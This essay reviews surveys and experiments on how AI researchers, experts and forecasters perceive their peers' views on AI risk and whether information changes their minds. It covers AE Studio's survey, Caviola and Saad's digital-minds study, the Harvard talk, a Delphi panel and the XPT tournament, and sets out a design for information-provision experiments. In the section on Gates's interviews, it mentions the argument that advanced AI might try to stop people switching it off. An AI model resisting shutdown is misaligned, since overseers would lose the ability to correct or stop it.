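A LessWrong commenter who had abandoned the alignment survey partway through argued that its sample was far from what people understand by "alignment researchers". The commenter expected a long survey from a little-known company to attract junior people who put a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, that 75% had done it for more than a year, and that respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many other organisations. It added that a $40 donation for about fifteen minutes amounts to $160 an hour.

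This reply shows that the sample included working researchers, but not that they were typical. An organisation appears on the list if a single employee took part, and most of the sample was under 30. The criticism matters more for the peer estimates than for the respondents' own views. If younger researchers pictured their senior colleagues as "the community", they could have described those colleagues correctly and still appear wrong.

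Another commenter asked how AE Studio had handled people who belonged to both communities. The survey of effective altruists was meant for people who did no technical alignment work, so it left out many of the effective altruists most eager to reduce AI risk, yet it asked respondents to predict the views of the whole movement. AE Studio answered that its main results held up when it filtered the data in different ways, but filtering cannot add the views of people who never took the survey.

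But this flaw probably explains only part of the error. Even if everyone missing from the survey had given AI risk the top rating of 5, they would have to make up about half of the movement to raise the average from 3.84 to 4.43. The commenter who asked about the overlap also expected the most involved members to care more about AI risk. AE Studio found no significant difference by years of involvement, though it admitted that years are an imperfect measure of involvement.

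### Predicting forecasts of digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts gave the probability that such a system would exist by 2040, then predicted the median answer of the other respondents in their own area of expertise. This is a better peer question than AE Studio's because it specifies a group and a statistic and has a single right answer. Caviola and Saad also based part of the experts' payment on how accurately they predicted the median.

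| Group | Experts | Average prediction of the median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their peers by 18 points (p = 0.01). That is the strongest result in the study, but Caviola and Saad report eight such tests. If nobody had any systematic bias, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one of eight independent tests would produce a p-value this low. The seven forecasters were wrong by almost as much in the opposite direction.

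The groups' predictions were also more alike than their opinions. Average predictions ranged from 30% to 42%, while median opinions ranged from 15% to 50.5%. Most experts seem to have had a similar idea of what a typical expert would say and adjusted it only a little for their own group.

Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the underestimates. The experts may have believed that they knew something their peers didn't, or that their peers were too cautious. People who expect digital minds soon may avoid saying so at work, which would make their view seem rarer than it is. The experts may also not have considered who would take part. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and most participants had some connection to communities that take the subject seriously.

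The explanation about participation fits another survey that they cite, in which Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned 582 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 50% chance by 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 34% for 2040, close to the 32% that the AI experts predicted for their peers. The two surveys used somewhat different definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. But perhaps the experts knew roughly what AI researchers think and misjudged which of them had joined the survey they were taking.

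A second peer question concerned the share of the public that would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one appeared. The AI experts underestimated their group's median by 3.6 points, the philosophers and scientists by 4.3, the forecasters by 6.5 and the digital-minds researchers by 8.4. None of these differences was statistically significant. All four groups erred in the same direction, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely.

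Caviola and Saad also checked whether the experts who best predicted their peers' answers held unusual views themselves. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the usual threshold, where chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The better predictors tended to expect digital minds to multiply faster, but Caviola and Saad point out that these experts may simply be good at guessing who else is in the sample, which is no reason to trust their forecasts about AI.

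This check relates the experts' beliefs to their accuracy and does not test for false consensus. The survey recorded the data such a test needs, each expert's own probability and predicted median, but with only 18 experts, it could detect only a very strong relationship.

### Asking about disagreement directly

A simpler question asks respondents how much they disagree with the typical AI researcher. They don't have to estimate a number, but their answers are hard to interpret. A researcher who gives extinction a 20% chance and disagrees "a lot" with the typical colleague might think that colleague would say 1% or 70%. And if half of a field says 1% and the other half says 50%, everyone can truthfully say they disagree with most of their colleagues.

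Surveyors would do better to ask whether a respondent's probability is above the field's median, below it or about the same. No more than half of a group can be above its own median, so if 70% of respondents say they are, at least 20% of all respondents must be wrong. Surveyors can also check each answer against the actual median.

In the invented group of a hundred researchers, all sixty who answered 5% or 20% guessed a median below their own figure, so they would call themselves more worried than the typical colleague. Only the thirty who answered 20% would be right. This question can therefore reveal a shared misperception, and it takes each respondent only a few seconds. It would provide little evidence about false consensus, because it doesn't record where each person thinks the median is.

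### What each survey can measure

| Survey | Average misperception | Gap between people who hold a view and people who don't | Truly false consensus effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, for 32 statements | Only from individual answers | Possible from individual answers, by correlating views with errors across the statements |
| AE Studio, 2024 | Roughly, because the two scales differ in meaning | Yes, from the published data | Roughly, with the same problem |
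| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | Yes, for two questions | Only from individual answers, in small groups | No, because two questions are too few |

None of these surveys measures the truly false consensus effect for extinction risk. None asked respondents to estimate their peers' extinction-risk probability, although the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, did have groups predict one another's forecasts. The nearest substitute is the NLP statement about catastrophe, which yields only an average misperception of one point.

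The largest errors in these surveys occurred where most people rejected a much-discussed view but overestimated its popularity. NLP researchers overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling, and alignment researchers overestimated their colleagues' expectation of imminent AGI. The surveys are not evidence that worried AI researchers overestimate how many colleagues share their worry, or that unworried ones overestimate how many are unworried. Both claims may well be true, since psychologists consistently find the false consensus effect in other groups.

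## Testing whether information changed a mind

In 2022 NLP researchers thought that nearly half of their field believed in scaling, when only 17% did. Learning the true figure might have changed some of their own views on scaling. Nobody can tell from that survey, or from later surveys of alignment researchers and digital-minds experts, because they recorded each belief only once. To find out, surveyors would need to ask people what they believe, give some of them information, and then ask everyone again.

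### The experiment, step by step

Economists have run many such experiments, on subjects from inflation to immigration. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, set out how to do them well. A version for AI risk would have six steps:

1. Respondents privately state their own belief, such as the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
2. They estimate the median answer of a named reference group.
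3. A computer assigns each of them at random to one of four groups, which experimenters call arms.
4. One arm reads the reference group's actual answers, another reads arguments about the risk, another reads both, and the control arm reads neither.
5. Everyone gives their own belief and their peer estimate again.
6. A few weeks later, the surveyors ask for both once more.

Random assignment makes the four arms alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from what they read or from chance. Asking respondents to estimate their peers' view again shows whether they took in the number they saw. Someone who reads that the median is 5% and still puts it at 1% either missed it or didn't believe it. The control arm should read something of similar length on another subject, so that boredom affects all four arms equally.

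When surveyors ask the same question twice, respondents may repeat their first answer to look consistent, or guess from the repetition that the surveyors want a change. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies in which asking beforehand made little difference to the results. Surveyors can check whether the same is true for AI risk by leaving out the first question for a few randomly chosen respondents.

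### Reading a change in odds

Raising an estimate from 5% to 10% takes much stronger evidence than raising it from 50% to 55%, though both are rises of five points. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction, divided by how probable it would be otherwise.

A respondent who moves from 5% to 10% raises her odds from 1/19 to 1/9, so she has treated what she read as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. Moving from 50% to 55% is also a five-point change, but it raises the odds only from 1 to 55/45, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Moving from 1% to 6% requires a ratio of about 6.3.

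Measuring changes in percentage points makes people near 50% look the easiest to persuade. Evidence that moves one respondent from 5% to 10% should move another from 50% to 68%. An analyst comparing a nervous audience with a sceptical one could therefore wrongly conclude that the nervous audience learned more than three times as much from the same talk.

### An invented result

In this invented experiment, each arm has 400 researchers. The percentages come from averaging each arm's answers in log-odds and converting the result back.

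| Arm | Before | Straight after | Six weeks later | Effect straight after | Effect six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | 5% | 5.5% | 6% | | |
| Peers' answers | 5% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| Arguments | 5% | 8% | 8% | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| Both | 5% | 10% | 8.5% | 1.91 | 1.46 |

The effects are likelihood ratios from a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

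with every term in log-odds. For the arm that saw its peers' answers, this is (−2.51 + 2.94) − (−2.84 + 2.94), or 0.33. The exponential of 0.33 is 1.39, so seeing the answers multiplied the average respondent's odds by 1.39, over and above whatever happened in the control arm.

If peers' answers and arguments were independent evidence, people who read both should have multiplied their odds by 1.39 × 1.49, or 2.08. The actual factor was 1.91. Some overlap would make sense, because one reason colleagues worry is that they have read the arguments.

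The control arm is even more important for interpreting the last column. Between the first session and the follow-up, it rose from 5% to 6%, perhaps because of some alarming news. The arm shown its peers' answers was still at 6.5% at the follow-up, but about two-thirds of that remaining rise also occurred in the control arm. Without a control arm, an analyst would wrongly conclude that most of the effect had lasted.

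Ordinary learning also fades, so fading alone does not distinguish conformity from persuasion. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw a professional forecast of a recession gave it a weight of 0.32 when revising their own forecast, and 0.13 two weeks later. In another experiment, on house prices, the weight fell from 0.18 to 0.13 over two months.

### What the control arm removes

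People who learn nothing from the survey may still change their answers. Some have seen news, some think harder the second time they see a question, and some correct a typo. Someone who typed 50 instead of 5 and later fixes it will appear to have changed their mind a great deal. These changes happen equally often in every arm, so subtracting the control arm's change removes them.

If the treatment group reads a passage about extinction and the control group reads an unrelated article, subtracting one group's result from the other's doesn't remove the effect of bringing extinction to mind, which the passage does whether or not it contains a good argument. One remedy is to give the two groups different information on the same subject. For example, surveyors could tell half the respondents that the ESPAI median was 5% in 2023 and the other half that it was 10% in 2024. Both statements are true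 and concern researchers' fear of extinction, so any difference between the groups must come from the number or its date.

Respondents who read a number may also move their answers towards it without thinking. To detect this anchoring, surveyors can show some people an irrelevant figure, or ask for the second answer in another form, such as "one chance in how many?". A follow-up survey also helps, since anchoring wears off quickly.

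Leaks between colleagues are harder to prevent. A respondent who has seen the real median may tell a colleague in the control arm before the follow-up. Assigning whole departments to the same arm would reduce this, but it would take a larger sample to reach the same precision.

### Who should move, and which way

Peers' answers give a respondent new information only to the extent that they differ from what the respondent expected, so respondents in the experiment estimate the peer median before they are shown anything. If half of them overestimate the median and half underestimate it, the true figure should move the two groups in opposite directions, and the average change could be zero even though everyone learned something.

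Haaland and colleagues recommend a regression that takes account of this:

change = β₀ + β₁ × treated × gap + β₂ × treated + β₃ × gap + error

Here "change" is the respondent's second answer minus the first, "gap" is the true figure minus the respondent's earlier estimate of it, and "treated" is 1 for people who saw the figure and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient β₁ is the weight people give to the figure. The coefficient β₃ captures any drift towards the figure among people who never saw it, such as those correcting typos. For extinction risk, the answers and the gap should be in log-odds.

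The median answer among the hundred researchers from the start was 5%, but those who answered 1%, 5% and 20% had guessed that it was 1%, 2% and 4% respectively. With a weight of 0.3, learning the true figure would move them to 1.6%, 6.5% and 21%. The most worried researchers would move further from the median, because they had learned that their colleagues were slightly more worried than they had guessed. If they dropped to 15% instead, they would be moving towards the group even though what they learned was a reason to move up, which would look like conformity or anchoring on the 5% they had just read.

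Learning and conformity would both push researchers who answered 1% upwards, so we can't tell from the direction of their change which one caused it. Those who answered 5% were already at the true median, so conformity gives them no reason to move, and a rise would point to learning.

### Measuring demand effects

Subtracting the control arm's change doesn't remove demand effects, because its members read nothing that hints at the answer the surveyors want.

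Surveyors can measure how much respondents change their answers to please the surveyor by making the hint explicit. They tell some respondents that they expect people taking the survey to raise their estimates, and tell others that they expect people to lower them. Suppose that in the invented experiment, respondents who saw no argument gave an average estimate of 5.8% after an upward hint, 5.2% after a downward hint, and 5.5% after no hint. The hints then changed the odds by about 6% in either direction. The arguments changed them by 49%, so politeness is unlikely to be the main reason for that change, provided an explicit hint has at least as much influence as an unspoken one.

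Haaland and colleagues report that people respond only moderately to such hints in surveys on economics and politics, but warn that the effect may be greater on sensitive subjects where respondents care about pleasing the researcher. AI researchers might be quite eager to please if the survey comes from a famous colleague.

Another check is to disguise the follow-up as an unrelated study. In Haaland and Roth's version, a market research company sent a generic invitation, and the new questionnaire had its own consent form and began with questions about other subjects. This works for members of the public who take surveys every week. AI researchers would probably recognise a second question about human extinction, so surveyors would have to place it in a longer questionnaire from another organisation.

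Surveyors can also ask respondents what they think the study was for. If those who guess correctly changed their answers much more than those who didn't, they may have been giving the answers they thought the surveyors wanted, although they may also have read the material more carefully.

### Separating conformity from learning

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied a similar problem in a 2014 experiment with clients of a financial brokerage. People may buy an investment because a friend's interest suggests it is good, or because they want to own what the friend owns. When one friend in a pair chose to buy, a lottery decided whether the purchase went through. The experimenters then told some of the other friends about the choice and the lottery result. Those who heard that the purchase had not gone through could learn from the choice but had no possession to match. Bursztyn and colleagues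 found that both motives affected what people bought.

Surveyors can separate conformity from learning by changing who will see the answers. Conformity should be stronger when respondents expect colleagues to see their names than when they answer anonymously, while learning shouldn't depend on the audience. Suppose seeing the same peer answers multiplies respondents' stated odds by 1.4 on anonymous forms and by 1.8 when the surveyors will publish names. The difference is probably due to conformity. The 1.4 is more likely to reflect learning, though people can also want to agree with their group when nobody is watching.

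Anonymity makes the follow-up harder because the surveyors have to match each person's answers without knowing who gave them. They can do this by having each respondent make up a code, as long as the respondent remembers it.

Surveyors can also vary how much the peers know. Someone who is learning should respond more to informed peers than to uninformed ones. In a study of ethnic discrimination that Haaland and colleagues describe, people updated more on information from experts than from ordinary people.

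Experts and non-experts usually give different answers, so it is difficult to compare their influence on respondents without misreporting what one group said. In ESPAI, however, respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median extinction-risk probability as everyone else. Surveyors could therefore truthfully attribute the same number to a well-informed group in one arm and to a less informed group in another. If both attributions shifted respondents' answers equally, learning would be a poor explanation for the shift.

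If respondents shift more toward experts' answers than toward other people's, that isn't proof of learning either, since people like to agree with those they admire. And some respondents won't regard worried people as informed. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 55% of the 671 ESPAI respondents who answered a question about other people's concerns thought those concerns arose largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The question wasn't specifically about worried researchers, but anyone who thinks the same of them has little reason to learn from their answers.

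### Correcting a misperceived norm

Information about peers can change what people do without changing what they believe. In 2020 Bursztyn and colleagues reported that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the true figure became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Many of them already held the view, so they mainly learned that acting on it was more acceptable than they had thought.

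The experimenters also had to check that the private support was real. One way to do this is the list method. Respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their answer to the sensitive one. Some get a list that includes the sensitive statement and others get the list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it.

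Suppose an AI researcher learns that half of her field gives extinction at least a 10% chance. Her own estimate might stay at 20%, but she might become willing to state it at a conference or sign an open letter. A survey that recorded only her public statements would count this as a change of mind. The experiment should measure both her private estimate and her willingness to state it under her own name, and report them separately.

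Outside cases like this, behaviour usually changes less than belief. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment that made people 12 points more likely to think that income inequality had grown, but barely changed their views on what to do about it. Similarly, a researcher whose estimate of AI risk rises from 5% to 10% may keep doing the same work.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

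Three studies have looked for changes of mind about AI risk, and none of them gave people information about their peers' answers.

| Study | Belief before and after | Control group | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews | No, only whether minds had changed | No | Yes, by self-report |
| Field | Yes, agreement with nine statements | Yes, readers of a magazine article | No |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Yes, probability in seven bands | No | No |

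Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates argued that highly intelligent systems might not do what their designers intended and might have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers objected or agreed, and at the end Gates asked some of them whether they had changed their mind on anything.

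Of the 58 people who answered, 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates added the question partway through the project and tended not to ask it of people who seemed frustrated or unmoved. If none of the others had changed their minds, the figure for all 97 would be 25%.

The follow-up is the study's best feature. Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied, an unusually high rate for a survey of busy people. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. People who had reported a change of mind in the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect.

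The researchers' reports of a lasting effect are good evidence that many of them remembered the conversation as having influenced them, but much weaker evidence of how far their beliefs moved, or even in which direction. A researcher could truthfully report a lasting effect if the interview had convinced her that the arguments were bad. The person asking about the effect had also made the arguments, so the answers may partly reflect a demand effect. Without a control group, we also can't tell how many researchers would have changed their minds over those months anyway.

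The interviews contain one measured shift. Of 30 people who said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine also gave a date when it might. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the date came later in the conversation, which suggests a revision. It could also mean that the interviewees eventually gave a date out of politeness.

### A randomised test with few readers

Field measured change directly instead of asking people whether they had changed their minds. Each expert rated nine statements, which Field had drawn from transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews, then read one of four texts and rated the statements again. Survey software assigned the texts at random. This covers one part of the four-arm design, the comparison between the "arguments" and "neither" arms.

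The three texts meant to raise concern were quite different. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarised the problem of controlling advanced systems, Bill Joy wrote mostly about other dangerous technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner told a vivid story about the near future. The fourth text, a Wired article on a technique for preventing malicious use of AI, is an imperfect control because it might make readers more worried about misuse or reassure them that engineers are dealing with it.

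Field found no clear shift and little difference between the texts. He took this as support for the idea that experts' worldviews resist new arguments. The sample was too small to show that. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If each person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.8, a comparison between two texts would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Few short articles are likely to have that large an effect on people who have thought about AI for years. The study would usually have missed a real shift of 0.2 points.

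The 24 people who stopped early could also have biased the results. If a text irritated sceptics so much that they quit, the remaining readers would be more receptive on average. Field would need to report dropouts separately for each text to rule this out.

He also asked readers whether they found their text plausible and convincing, and Russell's scored highest. These ratings measure approval, which can be high even when nobody's mind has changed. A safety researcher, for example, may find Russell completely convincing because she already agreed with him.

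### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience had 13 minutes for questions. Soares and Kestin ran the survey and wrote the study, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

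About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Their average probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change. In odds, the change in the average corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Evidence of that strength would move someone from the 2023 ESPAI median of 5% to 6.4%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also contains a much larger likelihood ratio, 3,734 to 1, which compares two explanations of why 29 people moved up and only six moved down. It means the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. It doesn't measure how strongly the talk persuaded anyone or how strong the evidence about AI is.

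The seven answer bands make individual changes hard to interpret. If we take the midpoint of each band, moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and moving from "under 5%" to "5–20%" implies one of 5.6. But a person who went from 59% to 61% would also have moved up a band, while one who went from 41% to 59% would have stayed in the same band.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

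| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Genuine updating would produce larger shifts among newcomers, since more of what they hear is new to them. But newcomers also hold their opinions less firmly, so a persuasive speaker or a sympathetic crowd would probably sway them more easily. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have rated themselves as less knowledgeable because the talk had surprised them.

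None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares rightly treat this as tentative. If experts were as likely to move up as people who knew "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would.

Without a control group, the rise can't be attributed to the arguments alone. Everyone heard them alongside other people who had chosen to come, and could hear how the audience reacted. The event therefore gave people both arguments and information about their peers, which the four-arm design separates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, even though the poll was anonymous.

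Forty of the 129 people who answered before the event did not answer after it. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise was 4.4 points instead of 6.4, so dropouts probably don't account for the whole effect. Nobody asked again, so we don't know whether the effect lasted until the following month.

### Does rising confidence show that people updated?

After the event, 31 of the 89 people were more confident in their estimate and seven were less confident. Those who raised their probability also tended to gain confidence (correlation 0.29). Kestin and Soares argue that this is a sign of belief updating, because people whose estimates changed felt clearer about the subject rather than more confused.

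Changes in confidence don't reliably show whether information changed someone's mind. Good evidence can make a reasonable person less confident. Someone who was sure that the risk was 1% might hear an objection she can't answer, move to 10%, and be much less certain of her new figure. Confidence can also rise without any evidence. Spending an hour with people who agree with each other would probably raise it, as would listening to a fluent speaker. Kestin and Soares themselves note that confidence increased even among people whose estimates stayed the same.

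The correlation is also modest, at 0.29, and familiarity accounts for some of it because newcomers changed more on both measures. Adjusting for this using the study's own figures lowers the correlation to about 0.22.

The top of the confidence scale raises a further doubt because its label, "Completely confident (firm, unchangeable view)", combines being sure with being unwilling to reconsider. Someone who has just changed her mind in response to an argument has an obvious reason not to call her view unchangeable.

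A useful test would compare this audience with one that heard an equally polished talk by a sceptic. If confidence rose just as much while probability estimates fell, the rise in confidence would come from listening to a good speaker. A follow-up could show whether people who gained confidence kept their new estimates for longer than those who didn't.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

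No published experiment appears to have shown a random selection of AI researchers their peers' real answers about AI risk and then measured their beliefs again. The closest study is probably *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. After each round, they could see histograms of other people's ratings and the reasons for them, and revise their own ratings.

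This is a Delphi study, a method that tries to improve a group's judgement by repeated anonymous consultation. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to agree with important people. But every expert saw both the ratings and the reasons, so there was no comparison group that saw only one or neither. If the experts' ratings grew closer together, they might have learned from the reasons, drifted towards the largest bar in the histogram, or realised that they had misunderstood a definition. The form was also pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a much smaller exercise in which nine cybersecurity experts revised their estimates after discussing them in a workshop, also without a control group.

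The missing experiment would need about 1,600 people, almost exactly the size of the 2024 ESPAI wave. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 respondents per arm, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. If researchers' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, that effect is a likelihood ratio of 1.25, or a move from 5% to 6.2%. Comparing each person's two answers reduces the number needed, because it removes much of the variation between people. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers, 280 per arm would be enough. Allowing for 30% to drop out before the follow-up raises this to 400 in each of the four arms. Measuring the overlap between arguments and peers' answers with the same precision would take twice as many people.

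LEAP could run a simpler version, since it already questions the same people every month. Splitting its 339 experts into a group that sees the panel's answers and one that doesn't would give an 80% chance of detecting a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. The organisers would have to show the answers to half of the panel before publishing them, because the control group could look up published results.

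## Change of mind in forecasting groups

In an experiment, surveyors can show some people an argument and others only their peers' answers, but members of a discussion group see both at once. A forecaster who reads a colleague's comment sees their forecast, the reasons for it and often the colleague's name. If she then raises her own forecast, any of the three may be the reason. Her colleagues also read her comments, so she has partly influenced the answers she is responding to.

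The most sustained attempts to change people's minds about extinction risk have taken place in groups, whose members barely changed their views after months of argument. To judge whether they should have changed them more, we need a way to measure how much their views changed.

### Weight on advice

Psychologists measure how far someone moves towards another opinion by calculating their weight on advice:

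weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who adopts it scores 1, and someone who moves halfway toward it scores 0.5. A negative score means they moved away from the advice.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 1%, learns that her group's median is 5%, and moves to 2%. Her weight on advice is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.25. Calculated in log-odds, it is (−3.89 + 4.60)/(−2.94 + 4.60), or about 0.43. The log-odds figure describes her update better, because she doubled her odds, which is a substantial move when going all the way to 5% would have multiplied them by 5.2.

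The weight a forecaster should give her colleagues' average depends on what they know. If she has four colleagues who are as well informed as she is and reached their views independently, her own view should count for a fifth of the total and their average for the other four fifths, a weight of 0.8. If all four got their view from the same essay, they count as one person and the weight should be 0.5. If she already knew what they thought when she gave her first answer, the weight should be zero, because their advice contains nothing new. This last case is common in forecasting exercises on AI risk, where most participants have known for years roughly what the other side thinks.

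The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial answer. Someone who moves from 4.8% to 4.3% after seeing a median of 5% scores −2.5, and a few such scores can distort an average. Analysts can report the median weight instead, or regress people's changes on their initial distance from the advice. They should also leave a person's own answer out of the advice. If three people say 1%, 5% and 20%, the group median is 5%, but for the person who said 1%, averaging the other two answers in log-odds gives about 10%.

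### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, see a summary of everyone's answers, usually with anonymous reasons, and then answer again. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

Anonymity doesn't prevent panellists from deferring to the majority. A histogram of their answers shows the majority position much more clearly than a conversation would.

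In 1996 Gene Rowe and George Wright compared forecasters who saw statistics about their group's answers, forecasters who saw the group's reasons, and forecasters who answered again with neither. Those who saw reasons were the least likely to change their forecasts, but when they did, their forecasts tended to become more accurate. In 2011 Fergus Bolger and colleagues found that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on changes of mind, whether or not panellists gave reasons for their answers. Convergence in a Delphi panel is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone.

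An organiser could test whether panellists follow the majority or the reasons by showing everyone the same histogram of forecasts, then giving a random half the majority's reasons and the other half the minority's. Both halves would move towards the most common forecast if panellists were following the majority, but in different directions if they were following the reasons.

### A Delphi panel on AI risks

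*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

As feedback on the risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones, panellists saw histograms, twelve comments in full, and a language model's summary of the comments. According to the summary, scepticism about practical safety measures dominated. A busy panellist might well have read only that sentence, and so been influenced more by the model's account of the majority view than by any expert's argument.

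Some of the published comments show panellists responding to one another. One had seen the histogram but did not follow it, and was surprised "that not more people" saw a high risk of toxic content in the arts and recreation sector. Another dismissed colleagues' claims about biased training data as "a mere hand-waving argument". A third picked up two colleagues' doubts about the meaning of "harm" and asked whether experts should count all the harm from an AI system or only what it adds to the harm people would suffer without it. The method is good for exchanges like this last one, since two people who are answering different questions can resolve their disagreement without either being wrong about AI. But the researchers chose these comments to illustrate patterns of reasoning, so they don't show how often panellists gave way to the majority.

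The working paper reports the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds. For ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk, its test of consensus requires at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match the median exactly (an appendix says 50%). A panel that agreed from the start would pass this test without anyone changing their mind. The test is also easier to pass when the median is 5, because at least half of the answers must then already be 5. This probably explains part of why 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3.

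The pre-filled forms favoured leaving answers unchanged, and 58 people didn't finish. Both would complicate any estimate of how far opinions moved. If people with unusual opinions were the most likely to drop out, the spread of answers would have narrowed even if nobody was persuaded. The team has published its data, and if the files include each round's answers, anyone could calculate how much weight the 214 finishers gave the histograms.

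Experts still disagreed about the severity of the risks after the last round. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, the highest of which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of reaching that level by 2030 under current policies. But they differed sharply over the probability of this level, especially for risks with no historical record. MIT (2026) warns against adding the figures for different risks together, because the categories overlap.

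### Four months of persuasion

The Delphi panel's experts had no particular reason to persuade anyone. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which gave 89 experts and 80 superforecasters an incentive to share their best arguments. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes how it worked:

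1. Participants submitted forecasts alone.
2. They joined online groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. After discussion, each person could revise.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Members saw the forecasts and discussions of other groups, and could revise a last time.

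Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. On some other questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts.

Collecting forecasts after every stage helps an analyst distinguish the influence of a forecaster's own group from that of the other group. Suppose a group of experts has a median of 4% when working alone, 6% after talking among themselves and 5% after meeting superforecasters. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would conclude that the tournament had made the experts more worried, and would miss the drop after they met the superforecasters. Comparing stages can't show whether people responded to arguments or to other people's forecasts, because each group saw both. Without a control group, it also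 can't show how much the news in those months would have changed the forecasts anyway.

In the end there was little movement to explain. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The final forecasts for 2100 were still far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
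|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| A catastrophe kills at least 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| A natural pathogen does the same | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |

People often misquote these results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives roughly 3% as the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI, but that was only the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger correctly gives 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction from any cause, but later gives them as the figures for AI.

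If both groups had moved to the midpoint, in log-odds, between their final AI medians, both would have estimated about 1.1%. Experts would have cut their estimate by almost two-thirds, and superforecasters would have nearly tripled theirs.

The disagreement extends beyond AI, since experts also gave higher figures for diseases. The two sides differed most on whether humanity will go extinct, and much less on whether a catastrophe will happen.

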